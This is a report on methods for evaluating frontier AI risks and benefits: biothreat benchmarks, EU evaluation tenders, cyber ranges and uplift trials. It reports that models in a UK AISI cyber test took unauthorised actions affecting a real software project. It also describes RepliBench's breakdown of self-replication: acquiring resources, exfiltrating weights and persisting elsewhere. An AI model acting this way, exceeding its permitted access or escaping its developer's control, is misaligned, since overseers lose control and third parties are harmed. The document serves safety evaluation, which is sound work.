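There are too few biological attacks to study in this way. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that, as far as they know, nobody who builds these benchmarks has planned or carried out such an attack. They relied on ten biosecurity experts, whose past or present employers include the FBI and the White House science office, and limited the project to bacteria.

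Ackerman and colleagues' framework has nine categories, from deciding to seek a biological weapon to avoiding the police, which are divided into 27 elements and 117 tasks. The experts marked each task as essential or merely helpful, and noted whether it applied to every attack or only to certain bacteria, aims or routes. Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote questions that an attacker might ask about each task. The researchers included the non-experts because a small group of extremists would ask more basic questions than a state weapons programme. The contributors wrote 2,991 questions, of which 1,361 remained after reviewers removed duplicates, irrelevant questions and those that someone could easily answer without AI.

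The team sensibly called its framework a "schema" instead of the usual "biothreat chain" because the process turned out to have feedback loops and alternative routes. For the same reason, multiplying success rates across the nine categories does not give the chance of an attack.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) turned the schema into a benchmark by collecting more than 7,000 candidate items and cutting them to 1,010, removing duplicates and favouring items that could reveal uplift. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) then tested the benchmark on one leading model, with people judging the answers, and concluded that the method was viable. A pilot on one model can show that the procedure works and identifies the areas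 of greatest concern, but not that a model with a higher score would be more dangerous in an attacker's hands.

Other teams have divided the same domain differently. An OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), used questions on five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Five stages are easier to manage, but none is specifically for choosing a target or evading the police, which Ackerman's team considered essential to include. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test of models that design biological mutations, has eight risk categories drawn from sources such as the Biological Weapons Convention, US executive orders and the EU's AI Act. A government can easily defend categories that come from its own laws. But those categories describe what legislators want to prevent and give little information about the steps at which attackers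 fail, so an evaluator would still need experts to find the obstacles within each one.

### Loss of control, and the European lots

UK AISI's RepliBench addresses a risk with even less history, that a model could copy itself to other computers and continue running there without permission. The institute worked backwards from that outcome to four abilities the model would need. It would have to obtain money or computing power, get a copy of its own weights out of the developer's systems, install the copy elsewhere and keep it running. RepliBench divides these abilities into smaller tasks that an evaluator can run in a closed environment.

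An evaluator can track improvement in the weakest ability without letting a model attempt the whole task. However, a model may succeed at every part and still fail to combine them. High scores also don't establish the model's propensity to attempt the task.

The European Commission divided its evaluation work much more coarsely. Its tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, seeks contractors to help the EU AI Office and splits the work into six lots. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total budget at €9.08 million, and a forum post, *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding up to €9.08M*, gives budgets for the first five lots.

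| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyber offence | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million |
| Software and methods for testing AI agents | about €1.1 million (the remainder) |

For the five risk lots, the tasks include workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. The contractors draw on these to build private tests, and also fit existing public tests into the same framework. It is right to define the risk first, because teams that start with whatever benchmarks they can find tend to work out only afterwards which risk the scores relate to.

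The lots differ in how well they suit the method. Cyber offence has recognisable attackers and recorded attacks, whereas "sociotechnical risks" has no obvious actor and no single outcome, so the contractor will have to choose actors and outcomes before it can write a pathway. The first lot combines four kinds of weapon, although making a nerve agent has little in common with building a nuclear bomb. The budget for the whole tender is also small, roughly what IFP would spend on a single TELOS benchmark, including staff and workshops.

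The non-profit FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the first lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consortium has three years to deliver, and its subcontractors include Nemesys Insights, where several of the bacterial framework's creators work. Europe's risk models may therefore closely resemble that framework, which would save time but make them more likely to miss any pathway the first team missed.

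### Starting from human abilities

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, based its 2025 AI Capability Indicators on human abilities rather than on threats. The nine indicators include language, vision, creativity and social interaction. Each has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability.

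The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives several reasons for measuring AI against human abilities. A modern economy contains thousands of work tasks, most of which need several skills at once, so a list of tasks is hard for a minister to follow. Human abilities are few and change slowly, so a scale based on them should stay useful as models improve. Benchmark scores alone also mean little to people outside the field.

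Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists built the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The builders relied on expert judgement where no good test existed, which was often the case for creativity and social interaction. The OECD rated AI between levels 2 and 3 across the nine indicators. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* lists GPT-4o at level 3 for language and robotic intelligence at level 2. The OECD set these ratings in November 2024, so they describe models that are now two years old.

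The indicators suit questions about jobs and schools. In 2026 the OECD compared them with what different occupations require and found that AI came closest to meeting the needs of routine information processing and administrative work. They are much less useful to the health ministry, because a level 3 in language does not show whether a model can move through a hospital network. The rating rule adds to the problem, because AI reaches a level only when its performance there is "robust and reliable". That standard suits an employer, who needs the work done properly every day, but a gang that can try ten times may need the model to succeed only once.

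Still, broad indicators have one advantage over threat pathways, which is that evaluators can use them without foreseeing the threat. A sudden jump in a general ability could prompt evaluators to check which of their pathways now look easier. Nine separate ratings add less information if one general ability explains most of the differences between models.

### Clinical trials and diplomacy

The same method works for benefits, with a researcher or an official in place of the attacker. IFP's main example for TELOS is clinical trials. The desired outcome is more working medicines at lower cost, and the pathway runs from the laboratory through small trials to large, expensive Phase III trials. Nearly 90% of promising drugs fail, often because they don't work well enough, which companies discover only after investing enormous sums. The ability to predict Phase III success from early data would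 remove this obstacle. IFP proposes that a consortium build an anonymised dataset of past trials, on which researchers could train and test models.

When a score will inform a decision, its threshold should limit each kind of error separately, because overall accuracy doesn't provide enough information. Suppose a company plans ten Phase III trials at $200 million each, and six of the drugs are going to fail (these numbers are also invented). A model correctly flags four of the failures but also flags one drug that would have worked, so it is right about seven of the ten drugs. If the company cancels all five flagged trials, it saves $1 billion but loses a working medicine. Whether the savings justify the loss depends on the medicine, and the 70% accuracy figure doesn't show how many working medicines would be lost.

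Past trials are also hard to use as tests, because a model may have read their results and could recognise the drug even with patients' names removed. The fairest test would be to have the model predict the results of trials that are still running, but waiting for those results could take years. The pathway also has later steps, since a correct prediction saves money only if the company believes it.

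Foreign policy is harder to break into testable abilities. *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls for tests of how models analyse escalation between great powers, judge diplomatic strategies and understand economic pressure. One of its examples is a State Department team that uses AI to draft options for countering Chinese activity short of war in the South Pacific. An evaluator could divide the team's work into establishing the facts, working out what each government wants, drafting options and predicting how others will react.

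An evaluator can check a model's answers on some of these steps, such as finding the relevant clause of a treaty or predicting whether a government will close a port. The choice between options can't be checked this way, because nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected option. Experts could grade the advice, but hawkish and dovish experts would grade it differently.

CSIS has also studied where models disagree about escalation and about whether states should cooperate. A department should know about these tendencies before it relies on a model, but a model that recommends escalation more often than other models could be biased or right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring encourages evaluators to test whatever machines can mark. A foreign ministry that ignored this warning could measure how well a model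 recalls treaties but learn very little about its judgement.

### Missing pathways, shared skills and tacit knowledge

Experts will miss some pathways. Ackerman and colleagues accept this, and add that attackers may be more motivated to find an unusual route than the benchmark's designers are. One of their responses is that a layered framework is easy to revise, since a new technique affects only some tasks. They also published the categories and elements so that others could criticise them. But they restricted the list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because the tasks, read in order, could serve as a blueprint for an attack. As with other secret tests, this means few people can look for gaps. A government could partly make up for this by having a second team write its own pathways without seeing the first team's, and by giving models some goals with no prescribed route.

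*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a rival scheme for classifying the misuse of biological AI, faults the bacterial framework for focusing on tasks and lacking an explicit scale of escalation. The criticism is fair, because officials cannot tell from a list of tasks which combination of successes should cause alarm.

Domains also overlap. The reviewers of the bacterial questions removed those about terrorism in general, such as how to communicate secretly, and kept them for possible use in other safety benchmarks. This keeps general skills out of the biological score, but if the government has no team for general security, nobody will test them. Europe's lots also overlap, since a model that writes convincing emails could help with both manipulation and cyberattack. The obvious solution is to test a shared ability once, separately, and use the result in every pathway that needs it. This also prevents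 double counting, since one underlying improvement can raise the scores on ten or twenty related questions and look like many separate improvements.

Tacit skill, which people learn by doing, is the hardest ability to test with a written task. The OpenAI study tried to get closer to it with troubleshooting questions based on real laboratory protocols, and with questions that might require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. It also used a virology test on which human experts averaged 22%. Such questions are much better than textbook ones, but the model still only produces text. A high score shows that it can give advice a skilled person would recognise as good. Only a trial with people can show whether a novice could carry out that advice. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly noted that an attacker needs materials and a laboratory, however much knowledge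 the model provides.

### From a score to a level of risk

Even with a perfect list of tasks, it can be hard to tell what a score means. Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that take a test of 100 questions. One answers 40 correctly and the other 50, so the second looks more dangerous. Sorting the questions into ten groups of ten shows that the first model got four right in every group, while the second got all ten right in five groups and none in the other five.

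If the groups were ten steps that an attacker had to complete, and the scores were success rates, the models' ranking would depend on the attacker's skill. A novice who relied on the second model for every step would certainly fail, but would have about a one in ten thousand chance of success with the first. An expert who could already do the five steps that the second model cannot would certainly succeed with that model, but would have about a 1% chance with the first. The total score does not distinguish these cases, so an evaluator has to choose the actor at the start.

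An average score also depends on how many questions each category has. The bacterial framework has 279 questions about acquisition and 91 about choosing a target. In a test with those proportions, acquisition would count about three times as much as choosing a target, only because the contributors thought of more questions about it.

Even a reliable estimate of the chance of success leaves out how many people will try and how much harm they will do. Access to a model can also affect the number of attempts, since it may make people confident enough to go ahead, and no capability test measures this effect.

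The ministry's 25% threshold depends on these other numbers. Suppose gangs make 100 attempts on hospitals each year, each success costs $4 million, and round-the-clock network monitoring would stop every attack for $100 million a year. The monitoring pays for itself once a quarter of the attempts succeed, so a model that raises the success rate from 15% to 27% changes the decision. If gangs made only 50 attempts, half would have to succeed, and getting better at crossing the network could not raise the rate that far on its own. If they made 200, the break-even rate would be 12.5%, and the ministry should pay for the monitoring before testing any model because the 15% rate is already higher than that.

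## Automated tests: question sets, agent tasks and simulated networks

An automated test measures what a model does with no person using it. The evaluator sets the tasks, runs the model and collects the scores, and can repeat the test fairly cheaply on every later model. In some tests the model answers written questions, in others it gets a computer and a job to finish, and in the most elaborate it attacks a simulation of a company's whole network.

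In its early lessons, the AI Security Institute described automated tests as a first screen that would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. If the results were worrying or surprising, specialists would spend another week or two trying to bring out more of the model's ability and studying its failures by hand. A large jump in capability would lead to several weeks of probing by experts, possibly including a trial with people. The institute wanted the automated scores to predict what the slower methods would find, and warned against drawing strong claims from the scores alone. That is still good advice for question sets, but it fits agent tasks less well, since a model that breaks into a computer during a test has demonstrated that ability directly.

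### Question sets

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, because a program only has to compare two letters. UK AISI thinks open-ended questions reveal much more about a model, but they take more work to mark. Experts write a rubric for each question, listing what a correct answer must contain, and a second language model marks the answers against it. UK AISI then checks these marks against marks from human experts.

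DualChem, which Scale AI made with CAISI, is a question set for chemistry, a dangerous domain. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, says its 600 questions cover designing, making and purifying molecules, checking the product and managing information. Chemists wrote the questions, PhD-level experts reviewed them, and government specialists advised on the scope and categories. None of the questions is an obviously harmful request. Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of how to synthesise a protein.

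The average score of about 50% and the best score of about 67% are hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. Sehwag reports that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without a model. If those tasks were as hard as the benchmark's, the best score was about twice that of an unaided graduate. A comparison with experienced chemists would be more useful to a government, because an attacker who can hire one gains little from a model that only outperforms graduates.

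The same participants scored about 48% with a model's help, well below what the best models score alone, although the participants may not have been using the best models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a similar gap in biology, where models working alone often outscored the novices they were assisting. An automated score therefore can't replace a measurement of how much a model helps a person.

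Small differences between models on DualChem are also unreliable. With 600 questions, the sampling error on a score of 67% is about four percentage points either way, so a model at 67% and another at 65% could easily be equally good. If a government ranked 30 models by these scores, the order of many of them would be largely due to chance.

DualChem also showed that models' ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Sehwag expected models to refuse most often when they judged a question to be high in risk and low in benefit, but told FedScoop that they did not. A model's own judgement is therefore a poor basis for a developer to decide which chemistry questions it should refuse.

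In November 2026 OpenAI published MedChemBench, a question set for a beneficial domain, early drug discovery. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes it as a test of how well models read molecular structures, interpret experiments and choose which compounds to test next. Its 99 questions come from 117 papers and patents, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most questions describe a research project at some point in its history, including the target, the aim, the compounds tried so far and some of the results. The model has to work out things the original researchers learned later.

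GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, earned 84.5% of the available points overall. It earned 95.4% on assembling molecular structures but only about half the points on choosing compounds and on predicting numerical properties, so the overall score overstates how much of a medicinal chemist's work it can do. A research funder would care most about the weaker areas, because choosing the wrong compound wastes months of laboratory work. Chemists have to predict trade-offs between compounds before deciding which to make. One question, for example, concerns three compounds that block a protein involved in cancer. In the real experiments, one worked in cells at a lower concentration, while another entered cells more easily and survived liver enzymes for longer.

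IT之家 also reports OpenAI's caution that the scores cannot show whether a model could discover a drug or improve decisions in a laboratory. OpenAI also could not rule out that models had already been exposed to the published sources.

### NIST's tests on unseen data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, addresses that last problem by grading models on data their developers have not seen. NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and receives measurements of how well the top models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

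NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three tests as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, with the public safety test using video. These subjects have little to do with attackers, and the programme looks more useful for steering research than for warning of threats. A health ministry with unpublished scans could submit them to find out which models read them best, without building its own testing team. That would be much cheaper than commissioning a benchmark through TELOS, provided the ministry already had good data with correct answers.

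NIST protects data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive but unclassified material, according to NIST's *FAQs*. This protection is enough for hospital scans but not for classified knowledge of weapons. NIST also warns against assuming that a model will do as well on new data or new tasks. With three tests, high scores show only that a model can do those three tasks. NIST hopes to generalise more once it has many datasets, and it plans hundreds of tests.

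The programme launched with results from one model, and its first phase will add very few models and tests. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary, so developers who expect to do badly can stay away. NIST will publish a leaderboard with a measure of uncertainty beside each score, which should at least discourage readers from making much of tiny differences.

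### Knowledge and doing

Models already do better than most specialists on written tests of dangerous science. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that they outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks.

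Having such a model does not necessarily give someone an expert's abilities. The person who writes an exam question already knows the answer and includes the details that matter. A novice looking at a cloudy flask in a laboratory does not know whether the relevant fact is the temperature, the age of a reagent or something that happened yesterday. The model can only base its diagnosis on what the novice thinks to report, and the novice must then carry out the advice by hand.

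Errors also build up over a series of steps, as in the hospital attack. If its errors were independent, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly would get through twenty steps without a mistake only about 12% of the time. A single unnoticed mistake can spoil all the steps after it.

A low score is somewhat more informative than a high one. If a model cannot answer basic questions about a step, even when the evaluator has tried hard to get its best performance and let it look things up, it is unlikely to guide someone through that step well. A high score is mostly useful for deciding where the government should fund slower tests.

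### Agent tasks

An evaluator can directly test whether a model can carry out computer tasks by running it as an agent, which means connecting it to software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it on a test computer and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. The evaluator then checks the result, such as whether the repaired program passes its tests or the stolen file is the right one, without having to judge how convincing the model's prose is.

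The standard agent task in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. UK AISI grades its challenges by the experience a person would need, from less than a year (apprentice) to typically more than ten years (expert). Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level challenge. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

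A high score on such challenges is good evidence of the particular skill, because flags are hard to retrieve by luck. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation and contains a planted weakness that is known to be there. An attacker facing a real system might search for a week and find nothing, and has to decide when to give up. A low score may mean only that the model ran out of budget.

Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write. The count normally includes the model's input, output and reasoning. An agent rereads its history at each step, so long tasks use up tokens quickly. When the history grows too long for the model to process, the software can have the model write a summary and continue from that.

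The simplest scoring is all or nothing, which suits a short challenge but discards information on a long one. A model that completes 31 steps of an attack and fails at the last one scores zero, the same as a model that never starts. Evaluators therefore divide long tasks into milestones and report how many the model reached. This gives earlier warning, since the average can rise for months before any model finishes. But the milestones are rarely equally difficult, so going from 10 to 16 could be a much smaller improvement than going from 16 to 18. They also follow the route the designers expected, so a model that found a shortcut could complete the task while missing several.

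### How much the set-up changes the score

UK AISI has measured how strongly these choices affect results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. The models could submit an answer, think again and submit another, and they made five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. The larger budgets improved results far more on some tests than on others.

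| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
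| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests already had large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues did not double the upper end of either, so the small gains there are unsurprising. The HealthBench result is more interesting because its budget grew more than six hundredfold with almost no effect. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models. On 12 problems, 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems.

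Allowing repeated tries raised scores on all five tests, by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, further tries added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it wasn't.

How much feedback a test should give the model depends on what the actor could find out. A hacker knows at once whether a stolen password works, so the test should return that result to the model. A novice growing bacteria might not learn for weeks that something had gone wrong, so a test that immediately corrected the model's mistakes would exaggerate how much the model could help.

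Repeated answers can also inflate scores through marking errors. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, and a small language model marked the exam. If the marker wrongly accepted 2% of bad answers, and its errors were independent, a model that submitted twelve bad answers would have about a 21% chance of getting at least one accepted. Such errors could explain some of the large gain on the exam. The researchers found that counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most tests. A user who cannot tell which of twelve answers is correct would have a success rate closer to those lower ones.

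The evidence that ordinary budgets are too small is stronger in cybersecurity, where finding a flag shows clearly that the model succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues included earlier UK AISI results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the tests had measured only part of what these models could do, even with a budget that most evaluators would consider generous.

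For some purposes, UK AISI uses a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do. For example, under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, but it did so on the sixth only after UK AISI removed the limit.

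The error probably grows as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. If a government tests each new model with the same small budget, it may miss much of the improvement. They recommend publishing the score as a curve that shows success at each budget.

The left end of such a curve would show the health ministry what a gang could do for a few dollars per hospital, and the right end would show what a hostile state could do if cost were no concern. If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, the highest measured score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

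The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker, a testing tool for organisations such as electricity utilities, takes a similar approach. Users can change one part of the set-up at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario harder in steps until the model fails, which shows how difficult a scenario it can handle instead of giving a single pass or fail.

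### Simulated networks

Real attacks require dozens of steps across many machines, so UK AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. The Last Ones, the first range on which UK AISI reported a complete attack, imitates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

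In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI expected both to do better with more tokens.

Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The model got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office technology, so the result does not measure how well it could attack the industrial part. In UK AISI's tests, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

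Ten attempts are too few to measure such changes precisely. Two versions with the same underlying success rate could, by chance, succeed three and six times out of ten, so the results on The Last Ones alone do not prove that the newer version was better. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower makes an improvement more likely.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and the attacker started with access to the network. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. A hospital with a network like The Last Ones could still be vulnerable to such an attack.

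UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it and followed the best security practices. The designers did not plant a route for the attacker, and experts had found no complete way through.

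| Range | Network | First models to finish | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Company with industrial controls, undefended | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Research company with strong security controls, no active defenders | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 |

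On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved the cyber range in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs instead of 12 because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that UK AISI had expected the range to stay unsolved "for a lot longer".

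Removing the planted route makes this much stronger evidence than the earlier results. In The Last Ones, the model was looking for something a designer had left for it, whereas in Zero Energy it had to find a way in that the designers did not know about, as a real attacker must. The older model's failures also show that the range was not simply easy.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% on this network, at the 95% confidence level. They don't provide a success rate for hardened networks in general, because all twelve attacks were on the same network. To estimate that rate, UK AISI would need to build ten or twenty different networks. The designers of this one may have made a mistake that careful companies usually avoid, though they were experts working with the NCSC, and most companies have neither such experts nor the NCSC's help.

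Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other reasons for caution. UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack with the public version. An error in the set-up also gave Astra a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed, the error cannot fully explain Astra's success, but it could have raised the success rate.

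There was also no security team watching. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, long enough that an alert team might have noticed the attack and stopped it. But an attack of that length fits into a night or a weekend, when many organisations have nobody watching. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. That seems sensible even with the caveats, because securing a network takes much longer than releasing another model.

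The fastest run cost about $50 in computing. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to track how far AI lowers the price of an attack, and a run on a range measures that price directly. If other networks cost about the same, someone with an unrestricted model could attack a thousand of them for $50,000. At that price, an attacker would not need to choose targets carefully, and a small hospital could not count on being too unimportant to attack.

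### From the range to a real network

Success on a range matters only if it predicts success elsewhere, and there is some evidence that it does. UK AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own cloud computing system. One found a real five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The tokens for that attack cost less than £150. UK AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

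In another example, Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. The two models' scores on the Zero Energy range are also far apart, which suggests that the range measures real ability. Neither example involved breaking into an organisation that was trying to stop the attack, so the biggest gap between the ranges and reality remains.

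That gap affects the measurement the health ministry most needs. In its invented example, the gang's weakest step was reaching the records server unnoticed, and a range with no defenders only measures whether a model can reach the server. The ministry could partly fix this at low cost by installing the alarms that hospitals normally use and ending a run once a model had set off enough of them. A better test would have a trained team defend the network, but people are slow and expensive, and their skill varies from run to run. UK AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

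More realistic tests are also more dangerous to run. In July 2026, models in a UK AISI cyber test with internet access took unauthorised actions that affected a real software project. UK AISI's *Incident Report* concludes that evaluators should have to justify internet access for each test, monitor runs as they happen and set limits in advance on what a model can do. Evaluators who cut off internet access should supply the tools that a model would otherwise download, because without them the model could fail at an attack that it would complete if a real gang were using it.

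## Trials with people, and evidence from real use

Automated tests measure what a model can do alone, but governments mostly worry about what people will do with it. Evaluators run experiments with volunteers to find out how much a model helps someone, and they collect incident reports and statistics on software flaws to find out what attackers are already doing. Both kinds of evidence are closer to real harm than benchmark scores are, but they usually arrive much later.

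### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, the organisers usually decide at random who works with a model and who works without one, because people who choose to use AI may already be keener or better informed than those who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify the study's design, what the researchers estimated or whether people did better or worse. Readers of a trial therefore need to check who took part, what the comparison group could use and what the organisers measured.

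*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical biology laboratory, which took place near Boston in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. They spent four hours a day for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

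Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. To keep AI away from the internet-only group, the organisers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, let people read forums but not post questions, and cut off email and messaging. Even so, four of the 76 people in this group later reported using AI occasionally. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

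Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). There were too few successes to tell whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A government that wanted to rule out a doubling would need far more participants, or tasks that more novices could finish.

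Partial progress was more informative. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but struggling participants may have been more likely to drop out, so comparing everyone originally assigned is more reliable.

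After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also designed an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is probably the most useful figure for a government, because it suggests that mid-2025 models did not triple that chance.

Part of the explanation is that the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice would struggle to spot such mistakes. Also, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard part is handling cells, since that is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

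Using the models more did not predict success at cell culture either. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, however, says that in the institute's own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither result is good evidence about whether using a model helps, because hard-working people may use every resource more, and people who are stuck may ask more questions.

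### Written plans and protocols

Models help novices much more when the task is on paper. UK AISI asked people without expertise to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the model group's success rate would have been about 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

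*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* reports an effect of similar size on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Some problems took up to 13 hours, so the test was harder than looking up a few facts.

These trials used different tasks, models and measures from Hong's, so the fourfold effect on paper and the 1.4-fold effect in the laboratory can be compared only roughly. The gap still suggests that models had helped much more with planning than with execution. A government would need the written results to see how much of the planning no longer required an expert, but if it relied on them alone, it would overestimate how close novices were to making a virus.

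Amazon ran a larger trial on planning, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The 527 participants, who had little relevant training, planned either a chemical, biological or radiological attack or how to smuggle nuclear material. One group worked with a model from the start, and another used only a search engine. A third group wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, which tested whether the model could improve an existing plan. The 67 experts who scored the plans did not know which ones involved a model.

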